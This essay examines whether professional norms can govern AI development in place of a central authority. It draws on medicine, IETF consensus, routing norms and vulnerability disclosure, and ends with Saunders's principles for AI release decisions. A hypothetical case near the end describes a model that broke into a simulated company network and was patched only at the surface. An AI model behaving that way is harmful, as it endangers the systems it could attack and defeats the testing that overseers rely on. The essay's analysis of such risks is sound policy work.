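# Governing AI development through professional norms instead of a central authority

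## What governing AI through professional norms means

People in most skilled occupations expect certain conduct of one another. Some researchers and engineers hope that similar norms among the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) could restrain its development and keep it safe, with no single body in charge. Doctors and lawyers do restrain one another to some extent, but they also have licences, courts and disciplinary boards behind them, which AI developers mostly lack.

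By late 2026, some developers were themselves asking for restraint. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers agree on common limits on what their systems can do, and stay within them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, welcomed the proposal but did not trust the industry to police itself. He argued that a company that sets a stricter standard than its rivals falls behind, so voluntary limits "reward whoever ignores them".

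An engineer at one of these companies faces a smaller version of the same problem. Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) call it a social dilemma, meaning roughly that each developer does better by going along, even if everyone would be better off if they all refused. An engineer who objects alone may lose the job while the project continues. Strümke and colleagues propose making AI development a profession, modelled on medicine. Gosier (2026) reports in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers* that the law professor Chinmayi Sharma wants a code of ethics that helps developers resist pressure for profit. Sharma (2025) would add licences.

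### The terms

A *profession* is an occupation with specialised knowledge, a declared duty to the public, and some power to admit and discipline its members. Medicine is the standard example. *Generative AI and the threat to the academic profession*, by the sociologist Mark Carrigan (2023), gives the classical account, in which a profession is a self-organised and self-regulating group of experts who control the application of specialised knowledge and use long training and formal qualifications to distinguish themselves from outsiders. That account leaves out the duty to the public, which matters a great deal for AI because a closed group of experts who decided who may train large models, and owed nothing to anyone else, would look more like a cartel than a profession.

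A *professional norm* is a rule of conduct, written or unwritten, that practitioners expect one another to follow whether or not the law requires it. Reporters who refuse to name a confidential source are following one, and some have gone to jail for refusing. A *code of ethics* is a written statement of a profession's norms, such as the one the American Medical Association first issued in 1847. Mark Frankel divided codes into aspirational, educational and regulatory ones, according to C4E Journal's annotated reading list *II. Frameworks & Modes*. Roughly, aspirational codes state ideals, educational codes explain how to apply them, and regulatory codes set rules specific enough to enforce.

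*Self-regulation* means that people or companies set and enforce the rules that bind them. The American film industry, for example, assigns age ratings to its own films. Much self-regulation is what lawyers call soft law. The legal scholar Gary Marchant defines soft law in Carnegie Council's *Approches non contraignantes de la gouvernance de l'IA* (2021) as a substantive commitment that government cannot directly enforce. Companies' internal policies and professional associations' codes both count.

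A *central body* is a single national or international authority with the power to set and enforce rules for all AI developers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has this role for American medicines. *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, wants something similar for AI.

*Polycentric governance* is governance by many overlapping centres of decision, none of which commands all the others. A large metropolitan area is an everyday example, with city councils, school boards and water districts each running their own affairs in overlapping areas. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren had metropolitan government in mind when they described "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other", a definition that the political scientist Michael McGinnis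 quotes. They left open, as an empirical question, whether such centres act independently or form a connected system. McGinnis stresses their point that nobody can presume the result will be orderly.

AI governance already has no central authority. The legal scholar Urs Gasser, in *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, finds multiple centres of decision with overlapping responsibilities, none of which holds ultimate authority. Legislatures, standards bodies, city governments, treaty organisations and AI companies all make rules. In *Governing AI With Intelligence*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he compares the landscape to the Amazon rainforest rather than a formal French garden. It remains uncertain how much of this governance professional norms could provide.

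### Who would have to hold the norms

The developers are a mixed group. A few frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build models at or near the limit of current capability. Managers and investors have a large say in what these companies' researchers work on. Academic researchers publish methods that anyone can use, and they teach many of the people whom the companies later hire. Other developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France, make open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The people who modify these models may not belong to any institution.

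A system of norms for all these people has to do five things. Medicine has some mechanisms for each, so it is a convenient example.

1. **State a standard.** Someone has to say what careful conduct is, specifically enough that two practitioners would usually agree on whether a third had fallen short. Medical societies publish detailed guidance.
2. **Get members to hold it.** A rule that nobody has absorbed will not survive a deadline. Doctors pick theirs up over years of supervised training.
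3. **Detect breaches.** Colleagues, patients, ethics committees and coroners all see some part of a doctor's work.
4. **Make breaches costly.** A doctor can lose the licence to practise, and an injured patient can sue.
5. **Cover everyone whose conduct matters.** The law forbids people without a licence to practise medicine, so leaving the profession is no way round its rules.

The jobs depend on one another. In a 1983 comparison of professional codes, the sociologist Andrew Abbott found that enforcement depends on how visible the misconduct is, according to a summary in C4E Journal. A profession that cannot see breaches will therefore punish few of them.

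In an interview, Stanford HAI's *Rob Reich* (2022), the political philosopher Rob Reich said that AI scientists face weaker professional penalties than biologists. When a researcher used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human embryos despite a moratorium, other scientists ostracised him, journals would not publish him, and the Chinese government eventually imprisoned him. In Reich's experience, almost nobody could name an AI scientist whom colleagues had ostracised over a model. He thought that even the maker of a system claiming to predict criminality from a face, which he likened to phrenology, would face no professional penalty.

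Reich also said that one company's code leaves society no better off unless it grows into an industry-wide practice, because it does not change whether bad practices happen elsewhere. That is probably too strong, since a bank that refuses to use a biased lending model spares its own applicants, whatever other banks do. But he is right about harms that a single careless developer can cause, because everyone else's restraint does little more than delay them.

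### A limited role for norms

The most direct treatment of the subject is a chapter by Gasser and Carolyn Schmitt in the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, which they summarize in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Role of Professional Norms in AI Governance*. They concede that professional norms can play only "a limited role" in governing AI and are certainly not a sufficient response. But they see them as a "reservoir of contextual norms" that could support various bottom-up ways of holding developers to account.

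Professional norms could govern AI development partly through negligence law. A court deciding whether a developer was careless needs a *standard of care*, the level of skill and caution below which a practitioner is liable for harm. Judges do not know how a careful engineer tests a model before release, but if engineers have already settled on a practice, the court can adopt it, giving the informal norm legal force without legislation. Regulators can use the same practice when drafting rules, and employees can cite it to show a manager that a shortcut violates professional norms.

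Privacy offers some evidence that practitioners' beliefs matter. Gasser cites research on American and European companies, which found that awareness, support from leadership and professional culture were critical to privacy outcomes, whichever legal approach lawmakers had chosen. He also cites a study of China's strict rules on generative AI, which found a wide gap between the law as written and the authorities' willingness to enforce it. Both findings are evidence that a statute is not enough by itself. They are weaker support for norms without law, since the companies in the privacy research all operated where some privacy law was in force.

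Professional norms can also lose their influence. The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that international AI governance has too many principles, declarations and advisory bodies with no binding authority. Each is presented as urgent but never enforced, so people gradually stop taking such statements seriously. Floridi distinguishes this from soft law that advances by steps towards binding rules. Gasser and Schmitt's hope depends on professional norms building towards binding rules in this way.

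### Why medicine is a hard model to copy

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and reviewers noticed that many resembled the classic principles of medical ethics. The European Commission's expert group, for instance, chose respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that AI was nevertheless not following medicine's path, because AI development lacked four things that make principles work in medicine.

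**Common aims and fiduciary duties.** A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own, as a doctor must with a patient. Doctors disagree about what health is, but they share a basic aim with their patients. AI development has no equivalent of the patient. Companies and their employees owe their main duties to shareholders, and the people a system affects and the people who paid for it may want quite different things.

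Mittelstadt considers the obvious reply that hospitals have budgets too and that private firms develop many new therapies. He answers that strict regulation keeps commercial interests from overriding the patient's. This is persuasive, but if regulation protects patients from hospitals' financial interests, then the state is partly responsible for medicine's good conduct. That makes medicine a poor example of professional self-governance for anyone who hopes to do without a central authority.

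Medicine has a long professional history, in which doctors and lawmakers have repeatedly rewritten its norms, often after something terrible. The American Medical Association's first code dealt with professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of patients; respect for the patient's own choices came later. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners. In the United States, the National Research Act of 1974 and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study and other abuses of research subjects. AI developers had no such history to learn from. They came from many disciplines with different habits and worked in large teams on systems that no single member fully understood, so they could seldom trace even a recognised fault to one person's decision. The two big computing associations, the IEEE and the ACM, had codes, but Mittelstadt found them short and theoretical,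 with little specific advice.

**Proven ways to turn principles into practice.** Philosophers call fairness an essentially contested concept, meaning that reasonable people interpret it in conflicting ways. Two engineers can both commit to fairness, and one will build a lending model that approves the same share of applicants from every group while the other builds one that makes errors at the same rate for each. Usually a model cannot do both. Doctors have similar disagreements, but they rarely argue from first principles at the bedside, because hospital policy, precedent and ethics committees have already settled much of the detail. Mittelstadt adds that agreement on a principle does not extend to the requirements someone derives from it, so each step from principle to requirement needs its own justification. Researchers had devised methods for building values into design, but they had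 tried them mainly in universities, where there is less time pressure.

**Legal and professional accountability.** A negligent doctor may face a malpractice suit and a medical board. The IEEE and the ACM could expel a member, but that person could keep working as before, since in most countries nobody needs a licence to write software. This part of the argument has the most data behind it. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. A company gives up nothing by signing an unenforced code, and may improve its reputation.

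The diagnosis has limits because Mittelstadt was writing about principles meant to cover every use of AI, from insurance to criminal sentencing, and agreement is shallowest on such broad principles. A narrow rule against a danger that nearly all developers recognise would need much less agreement than "fairness" does. Mittelstadt also doubted that the individual practitioner was the right target, because developers work within the limits their employers set. He wanted an ethics of AI businesses alongside the ethics of AI professionals, and he suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems.

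Legal accountability has changed most since 2019. The EU's AI Act, still a draft when Gasser surveyed the field, is now law. However, it places its duties on organisations, and those duties are taking effect slowly. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed those for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Methods for applying principles have also multiplied. Reich described, for example, how Stanford began requiring an ethics review of projects that sought grants from its AI institute, though Mittelstadt would have expected such methods to take hold first at a university.

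Professionalisation has advanced much less. Pachocki's proposal suggests that some developers now share an aim, but a proposal creates no fiduciary duty to the public. In September 2026 the deputy president of Britain's chartered institute for IT was still telling the AI industry that it needed to "professionalise" (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). A month later Giorgos Tsetis (2026) complained in *Fortune* that no one was personally accountable for AI, and *AI-driven tech layoffs suck, but might lead to certification* (Bellack, 2026) still treated the licensing of software engineers as a possibility.

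## How internet engineers and security researchers set norms

Software engineers have never been licensed as doctors are, yet some of their norms have spread across the world. Phones load web pages using rules that engineers worked out on open mailing lists and that nobody had the power to impose. People who find security flaws in software also mostly follow a shared routine for reporting them, usually without being legally required to. Many of these engineers and researchers have the same training as AI developers, and some have the same employers, so their experience is probably a better guide than medicine's to what AI developers could do without a central body.

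### How the Internet Engineering Task Force decides

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards, including those for email. Most of the work happens in working groups, each with a chair and a mailing list, and anyone may join one. An engineer with a proposal posts a draft. Others criticise it, the engineer revises it, and this can go on for years. When the draft seems ready, the chair makes a "last call" for objections. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), a committee of senior participants, then reviews the draft, and the IETF publishes it as a Request for Comments, or RFC.

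*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014), published as RFC 7282, explains how such a group reaches a decision. It starts from a slogan that the engineer Dave Clark coined in 1992, that the IETF rejects "kings, presidents and voting" and believes in "rough consensus and running code". Running code is software that works, and a design that somebody has built and tried counts for more than one that only looks good on paper.

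The IETF decides by rough consensus, partly because it cannot easily vote. It has participants but no members, so nobody could say who was entitled to vote. Resnick also thinks voting produces worse engineering. He wants the chair to look for unanswered objections and ignore the headcount. Suppose a hundred people support a new protocol, and five point out that it will congest the network and has no way to back off when that happens. If nobody answers the five, there is no rough consensus.

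The same reasoning can favour a tiny minority. In another of Resnick's examples, a handful of experts consider one colleague's favourite algorithm and decide that a well-tested one is safer. The colleague then gets a hundred people to write in support of the favourite, mostly from the same company and some from sales and marketing. The chair asks each of them for new information and nobody has any, so the chair may still declare rough consensus for the tested algorithm.

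The group must therefore answer each objection, but it need not change the design. Resnick advises chairs to ask whether anyone cannot live with a choice, because asking whether everyone likes it will always produce complaints. He also warns against accepting agreement when an objector has given up from exhaustion, or when two people have agreed to drop their objections to each other's proposals, because the problems they raised remain in the design. At meetings, a chair may ask people to hum for or against an option, which shows roughly how much support it has without a count. Resnick wants chairs to use the hum to start the discussion, never to settle it.

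This process relies heavily on the chair, who must judge whether the group has really dealt with an objection. Participants can appeal, but Resnick admits that many groups had drifted into a process indistinguishable from voting.

Resnick's own document had to go through a version of this process. A draft was circulating by March 2013, and in October the steering group (IESG) asked the whole IETF for comments in its *Last Call* (2013). One reader complained in *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) that Resnick was changing IETF practice while claiming to clarify it. The reviewer pointed to an older guideline under which the "dominant view" of a working group prevails. In the published version, Resnick quotes that guideline and openly disagrees with it.

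AI developers could copy much of this. A company could not win an argument about safety by sending more employees to the meeting, and a lone researcher with a serious objection could hold up a popular proposal. But the IETF mostly argues about things that engineers can test. They can build a protocol and see whether it congests a network. It is harder to test whether a much more capable model would remain under human control, so a chair would have less evidence for deciding whether someone had answered an objection.

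### Turning a value into a design requirement

In 2013 newspapers revealed that the US National Security Agency and its allies were collecting internet traffic on an enormous scale. IETF participants debated the news that November at a meeting in Vancouver, and six months later they formalised their decision in RFC 7258 (The Register, *IETF plans to NSA-proof all future internet protocols*, 2014). The document, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014), records the IETF's consensus that protocol designers should counter mass surveillance where possible.

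Privacy is a political value, and people in the IETF presumably disagreed about what governments should be allowed to do. Farrell and Tschofenig avoided that argument by using "attack" in a technical sense, for behaviour that subverts the intent of people who are communicating, without their agreement and whatever the motive. A spy agency, an advertiser and a criminal can use the same technique, and because a protocol cannot distinguish between them, engineers cannot block one and let the others through. Somebody who thought a particular surveillance programme was justified could still accept this description of the engineering problem.

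Anyone who writes an IETF specification need only be able to explain, if asked, whether mass monitoring is relevant to the design and what they have done about it. Farrell and Tschofenig did not demand a new section in every document, but they wanted reviewers to raise the matter early because changing a protocol's basic architecture late takes a great deal of work. They also accepted that operators need some monitoring to run a network and that spam filters have to read messages. They left the balance between these needs and preventing mass monitoring to emerge from real cases.

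Mittelstadt argued that AI developers had no proven way to turn ethical principles into practice. The IETF had one in this case because it could add the question to its existing review process. AI companies also review their models before release, and they could agree on a similar question for every team to answer. This would be harder for them because each company conducts its own reviews privately, whereas IETF participants can read one another's drafts.

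Farrell and Tschofenig acknowledged that the IETF "does not control the implementation or deployment" of what it specifies. Encryption became normal on the web over the following decade, as browser makers began to warn users about unencrypted sites and some organisations gave away the necessary certificates. These groups probably contributed as much to the change as the IETF did.

### Voluntary norms for routing

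The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, which announce to one another the addresses they can reach. They do this using the Border Gateway Protocol, which has no built-in way to check whether an announcement is true. A network can claim somebody else's addresses, maliciously or by mistake, and receive traffic meant for them. *Mind Your MANRS* (Du, Testart and colleagues, 2022) notes that this harms an internet provider's customers more often than the provider itself, which weakens the provider's reason to invest in prevention.

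In 2014 a group of network operators started Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS) to deal with this. Internet providers that join MANRS promise to register the routes they intend to announce, check their customers' announcements before passing them on, and keep their contact details up to date. Siddiqui (2017) told Australian network operators that the initiative was meant to spread through market forces and peer pressure. There was little enforcement. The Internet Society, the non-profit that hosted MANRS, sent each operator a private monthly report and declined to publish details of which operators were falling short.

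Du and colleagues checked the members' behaviour against public routing data. In May 2022, over 95% of member networks met the requirement to register their routes, and over 83% met the one to filter out false routes. Members were also more likely than non-members to follow these practices. That is encouraging for norms with so little enforcement, though careful operators may have been more likely to join.

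According to the Internet Society's *85% of MANRS Members Conformant to Actions 1 and 4*, 25 of the 27 large transit providers in the scheme did not fully meet the filtering requirement. Perfect filtering is hard for large networks because they have complicated relationships with hundreds of customers. The 141 members that fell short handled nearly 97% of the address space that MANRS networks passed on, but only 1.5% of the total was wrongly registered, so a pass-or-fail test makes the big providers look worse than they were. It is still awkward for a voluntary scheme if nearly all of its most important members miss the standard.

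MANRS did worse on source address validation, which means blocking outgoing packets that carry a false sender address. Attackers use such packets to flood a victim with traffic while hiding its source, so blocking them mainly protects other networks. Du and colleagues report that *Network hygiene, incentives, and regulation* (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, 2019) found no evidence that MANRS members were more likely than other networks to block these packets. Luckie's team also tried various ways of getting networks to fix the problem. They succeeded with 352 blocks of 256 addresses, but roughly ten times as many stayed unfixed.

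MANRS recommended source address validation to internet providers but did not require it, so members may have ignored it because it was optional. But an operator that registers its routes helps protect its own addresses from hijacking, while one that validates source addresses gets very little in return. If that explains why members registered routes more often than they validated source addresses, people comply with voluntary norms mainly when compliance is in their interest anyway.

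MANRS has since moved towards checking compliance. The Internet Society's *MANRS+* describes a stricter tier for providers, with measurements and audits. Filtering is particularly hard to measure, so SIDN Labs, a Dutch research group, built a prototype of the tests and tried it in a simulated network. The group found no major obstacle to running the tests on the real internet.

### The bargain over software flaws

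Security researchers faced a different problem, because publishing a flaw helps both people who want to fix it and people who want to exploit it. In the 1990s, a researcher who privately told a software company about a flaw might hear nothing for months or receive a legal threat. Many researchers turned to *full disclosure*, which meant publishing every detail at once, often on a mailing list called Bugtraq. Users could then protect themselves, and the company could no longer ignore the problem. Companies complained, with some justification, that full disclosure helped criminals exploit flaws before a fix existed.

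Most of the field eventually accepted a compromise called *coordinated disclosure*. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the company, sets a deadline for fixing it, and publishes when the deadline passes, whether or not a fix is ready. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the best-known deadline. According to Tech Brew, Google and Microsoft fell out in 2015 after Google held rigidly to the 90 days and disclosed a flaw. The norm survived the dispute, and in 2021 Project Zero began to allow another 30 days for users to install a fix.

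Unlike most professional norms, the 90-day disclosure deadline doesn't need a regulator or disciplinary board, because researchers can enforce it themselves. They already have the information that the company wants kept quiet, and the company knows they will publish it if 90 days pass without action.

AI companies have adopted the norm of coordinated disclosure for flaws they find in other people's software. OpenAI announced its policy in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), arguing that the practice would become necessary as AI systems grew more capable. Within about a year, AI had put the whole system of coordinated disclosure under strain.

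### When AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its most capable models to find and fix security flaws. Anthropic also uses the models to search open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, and keeps a public ledger of flaws it has reported or plans to report. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in November, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives its counts.

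| Status in Anthropic's ledger, 2 November 2026 | Entries |
| --- | --- |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the models' total findings grew by nearly 12,000 in two months, to 37,966, while the ledger showed only 15 more fixes. Its author, Patrick Garrity, called the numbers damning.

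They are probably less damning than he thought. The 37,966 are candidates, most of which humans had not yet reviewed, so we shouldn't expect as many fixes. The ledger also seems to lag behind the actual fixes. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 patched flaws on the same date, out of 5,087 it had reported to 680 projects. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard showed 421 in September. By that measure, maintainers had fixed about 200 more flaws in two months, rather than 15. Cornelißen (2026) also points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly fix flaws they find in their own products, and those fixes never reach the ledger.

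Even so, about seven in eight of the reported flaws had no known patch. Many of the reports were recent, and some of those flaws will get fixed. But people were clearly the bottleneck in both checking the findings and repairing the software. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 94% of those as real. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without that independent check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them.

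This moves the work of checking onto the maintainers. According to VulnCheck, curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had received 34 of the reports that were public by then. Its maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, and they had nine left to assess. AI can also write patches, but in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet found that two leading models from earlier in 2026 seldom fixed a difficult flaw completely without breaking something else. They tested only six flaws, all complex, and newer models may do better.

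Project Zero and Anthropic responded by shortening their deadlines, within three days of each other. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November that Project Zero would publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, with the deadline falling to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Project Zero was finding several flaws a week in software where it had once found a few a year, and attackers were increasingly likely to find the same ones. Silvanovich also dropped the extra 30 days for installing a fix, because attackers can now use AI to work out almost immediately what a patch repairs.

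Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Silvanovich, by contrast, refuses to set deadlines by severity, since a flaw's severity does not affect how likely an attacker is to find it. Anthropic will also usually wait 30 days after a patch before publishing the full technical details, the kind of delay that Silvanovich considers pointless. No authority will choose between the two policies, so a maintainer's deadline will depend on who finds the flaw.

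This is fast compared with the EU's repeatedly delayed timetable for AI rules, and the reasons are public, so outsiders can dispute them. The weakness is in who gets consulted. Project Zero asked the vendors to which it reports the most flaws, and they persuaded it to tighten the deadline in stages, partly because some companies might otherwise give up on meeting it. A volunteer with one small project probably had no such influence. Anthropic does try to soften the effect. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to agreeing on a manageable pace before it sends a project a large batch of reports.

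Anthropic also acknowledged that it was withholding serious flaws past its own 90-day deadline for publishing them. It gave the maintainers another 30 days. That may well have been the right decision for users, but Anthropic had set the deadline for itself and decided alone to extend it.

### Who pays for a norm

Most internet standards spread because adopters benefit from them. An email program that ignored the common standard could not exchange messages with programs that followed it, and each new user makes the standard more useful to everyone else. Restraint in AI development, by contrast, usually puts the company that practices it at a disadvantage. A company that spends six more months testing a model bears the cost of the delay and may lose customers to rivals in the meantime.

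Source address validation is a closer match because one party does the work and others benefit. MANRS members did no better at it than outsiders. CAIDA, the American research group that measures the problem, lists several ways to hold networks responsible for neglecting it. A profession can rely on some of these, such as altruism and public shaming, but regulation and legal liability require a government or a court.

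Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who waits 90 days to publish a flaw gives up quick publicity, and perhaps the chance to sell the flaw, but still gets the credit. Some AI norms could require similarly small sacrifices. For instance, Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposes that AI developers tell one another about significant risks in their models and how to reduce them. A company could do that and still release its model on schedule. Agreeing not to build the model would be a much larger sacrifice, and nothing in the internet's history suggests that engineers would keep such an agreement just because their peers expected it.

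## Codes, oaths and training in judgement

Some reformers hope to change AI developers themselves, so that they take care even when it puts them at a disadvantage and nobody makes them. They have proposed codes of ethics, public oaths and training in moral judgement. Experiments on codes and oaths have mostly produced modest results.

### The ACM code of 2018

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and revised it in 2018, for the first time since 1992. The revised code begins with general principles, such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy, then sets out the duties of practitioners and their managers. Members must evaluate systems thoroughly and take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers must keep reassessing them while the system is in use, or not deploy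 it. Members must report signs of danger, and may need to go outside their own organisation if its leaders do nothing.

The clause about unpredictable risks is strict for frontier companies, because nobody can reliably predict everything a new model will do. A company that followed it would have to keep testing each model for as long as people used it. But the code doesn't specify how often to test or what result should lead the company to withdraw the model, so two conscientious engineers could still disagree about a particular launch.

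The ACM and the IEEE Computer Society share a separate, more detailed code, the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*. It has a short version containing general aspirations and a full version with examples. The preamble explains that engineers need both because aspirations without details can become "high sounding but empty", while details without aspirations become legalistic and tedious. For frontier AI, the details would have to include which tests a model must pass, and somebody would have to rewrite them every few months.

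### Oaths for AI scientists

A member of the ACM may never have read its code. Somebody who takes an oath at least has to say the words.

In *Do we need a Hippocratic Oath for artificial intelligence scientists?* (AI Magazine, 2021), Nikolaos Siafakas, a professor of thoracic medicine, proposed an oath for students to take at graduation or when they earn a licence. They would swear to make AI beneficial and safe, to use it to improve space travel, and never to use it to develop autonomous, nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. They would also promise to declare conflicts of interest and to prevent misconduct "even if my life is in danger".

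Siafakas believes that most people who take an oath will feel bound by it. He also thinks an oath could protect scientists from employers who want to misuse their work, presumably because they could point to it when refusing an order. The philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist Joseph Rotblat had proposed oaths for scientists decades earlier, but these never caught on. Siafakas suggests they came too late, after the nuclear arms race had begun, whereas AI scientists can still take an oath before anyone builds a superintelligence. He admits that the Hippocratic oath did not prevent the crimes of Nazi doctors or the Tuskegee study.

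Dana Suskind (2025), a surgeon, proposed a nine-promise "Hinton Oath", named after Geoffrey Hinton, in the TIME article *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say*. She had just watched her son recite his medical oath. Engineers would promise, for instance, not to build systems designed to deceive, and to ask before deployment who benefits and who bears the risks. She offered the oath as a starting point for people who know the field better. Sharma's licensing plan also uses the word oath, but would back it with the power to withdraw a licence.

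Suskind's promise "I will not create tools that cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed" comes closest of his promises to what people fear from advanced AI, but it is hard to apply. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once others have downloaded it, so on a strict reading no engineer who took the oath could publish one. Engineers at Mistral or DeepSeek would presumably read it less strictly, and Suskind names nobody who could settle the question.

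### Judgement as a habit

Virtue ethicists would expect this difficulty with any list of promises. Following Aristotle, they hold that people learn to act well much as they learn a craft, by practising, watching others who do it well and working through particular cases. Rules help beginners, but no rule covers every situation, and seeing which rule applies takes judgement.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor applied this view to technology in *Technology and the Virtues* (2016). She argues that nobody can foresee how new technologies will change people's lives, so a rule written for today's systems may be useless or harmful in ten years. She recommends cultivating traits such as honesty, humility and courage, along with the practical wisdom to use them in unfamiliar situations. In 2022, the AI ethicist Thilo Hagendorff proposed a shorter list for AI developers: justice, honesty, responsibility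 and care. He added prudence and fortitude because developers who mean well can still deceive themselves or give in to pressure from colleagues.

An AI company might train judgement by having a junior tester sit in while a senior colleague decides whether to hold back a model and explains why. Later the junior would make the recommendation and the senior would criticise it. After twenty such cases, the junior may notice a worrying result that no checklist mentions. Doctors train in roughly this way, but they have decades of cases with known outcomes to learn from. Few people have ever had to decide whether a frontier model was too dangerous to release, and they usually did so in private.

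### Saunders's principles and a release decision

William Saunders worked for three years on the OpenAI teams trying to work out how to control systems more capable than people. After resigning, he set out eight principles in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He explains that he wanted rules that would still limit the damage if he turned out to be biased, misinformed or manipulated. He had in mind the Manhattan Project scientists, many of whom joined to stop Hitler from getting the atomic bomb first and kept working after that danger had passed.

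An invented case shows how the principles would work. A company has finished a model that programs better than anything on the market. It broke into a simulated company network when a tester asked it to. The engineers then trained it to refuse such requests, and it now refuses every one in the test set. The chief executive wants to release the model on Friday, having heard that a rival will soon launch something similar. The head of testing has to advise whether to release it.

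Saunders first tells decision-makers to seek the broadest and most legitimate authority possible. At least one person without a conflict of interest should take part, which rules out leaving the decision to the chief executive. Saunders also distrusts the judgement of people who have spent years making a system safe, such as the head of testing. The head of testing could bring in a government testing institute, or security staff from the kind of company the model might attack. The chief executive may object that outsiders would leak secrets. Saunders would accept this only with evidence of a specific threat, and he notes that a company can consult people about hypothetical cases long before it has a model to hide.

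His second principle is not to impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. He ranks the kinds of evidence a company might have, from best to worst:

1. A mathematical proof that the risks are impossible, which he thinks nobody can produce for AI.
2. A solid theory that allows precise estimates of risk, as in nuclear physics.
3. A *safety case*, meaning an argument that dangerous behaviour cannot happen, which scientists broadly accept and tests support.
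4. Extensive tests that try to bring out dangerous abilities and fail.
5. Tests that do bring them out, after which the developers understand the cause and fix all similar problems.
6. Tests that bring them out, after which the developers patch only the specific behaviour.
7. An argument for safety in which independent reviewers have found serious holes.
8. An argument for safety that no independent reviewer has seen.
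9. "Vibes", or a general impression that the system is probably fine.

The company in the example is at the sixth level. Saunders calls that unacceptably dangerous where a catastrophe is possible, because developers who don't understand a problem cannot know how many similar ones remain. The head of testing could ask for time to find out why the model agreed to break in, which might get the company to the fifth level. She would also have to weigh the benefits of release as rigorously as the risks. Saunders tentatively suggests that benefits 1.1 times as great as the harm would not justify a release, but benefits ten times as great might. A tenfold margin seems too demanding for many decisions. A model that helps defenders find security flaws will also help some attackers, and releasing it could be right even if the benefits were only three times the harm.

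The next four principles concern races. Saunders says people are racing when they justify an otherwise harmful step by arguing that the world is better off if they win. If the company is releasing on Friday because of the rival's launch, it is racing and needs an exit strategy. It should have written down in advance when it would stop, for example once it had a six-month lead. After stopping, its staff could still work on making existing models more reliable.

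The company also needs accurate intelligence about the race, not just a rumour. The head of testing could compare the rival's released models with her own company's. She might find that the rival has kept up largely by copying, in which case it may not be able to overtake. She should also ask how bad it would be if the rival launched first. Saunders thinks some Western AI companies would be more responsible with dangerous technology than others, but he isn't sure how large the difference is. If the rival's safeguards are about as good, the public gains little if her company wins.

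Saunders also wants racers to seriously try alternatives, even ones that will probably fail. The chief executive could phone the rival and suggest that both companies wait for the same outside test. A call takes almost no effort compared with the race. Saunders also suggests hiring an opponent's best scientists and competing on safety. He lists sabotage too, which governments have used against nuclear programmes, but he would not condone it today, or at any time by anyone except a government.

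The seventh principle is not to give power to people or structures that nobody can hold accountable. Saunders's example is the physicist Leo Szilárd, who with Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. In 1945 Szilárd organised a petition asking President Truman to offer Japan surrender terms before using the bomb, but it never reached him. Under this principle, the head of testing might refuse to approve the model unless a board had real power to withdraw it later.

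Finally, people should notice when they can no longer uphold their principles. The warning signs include being denied information and seeing bad decisions go uncorrected. If the chief executive releases the model on Friday regardless and won't explain why, Saunders thinks the safest default for the head of testing is to leave.

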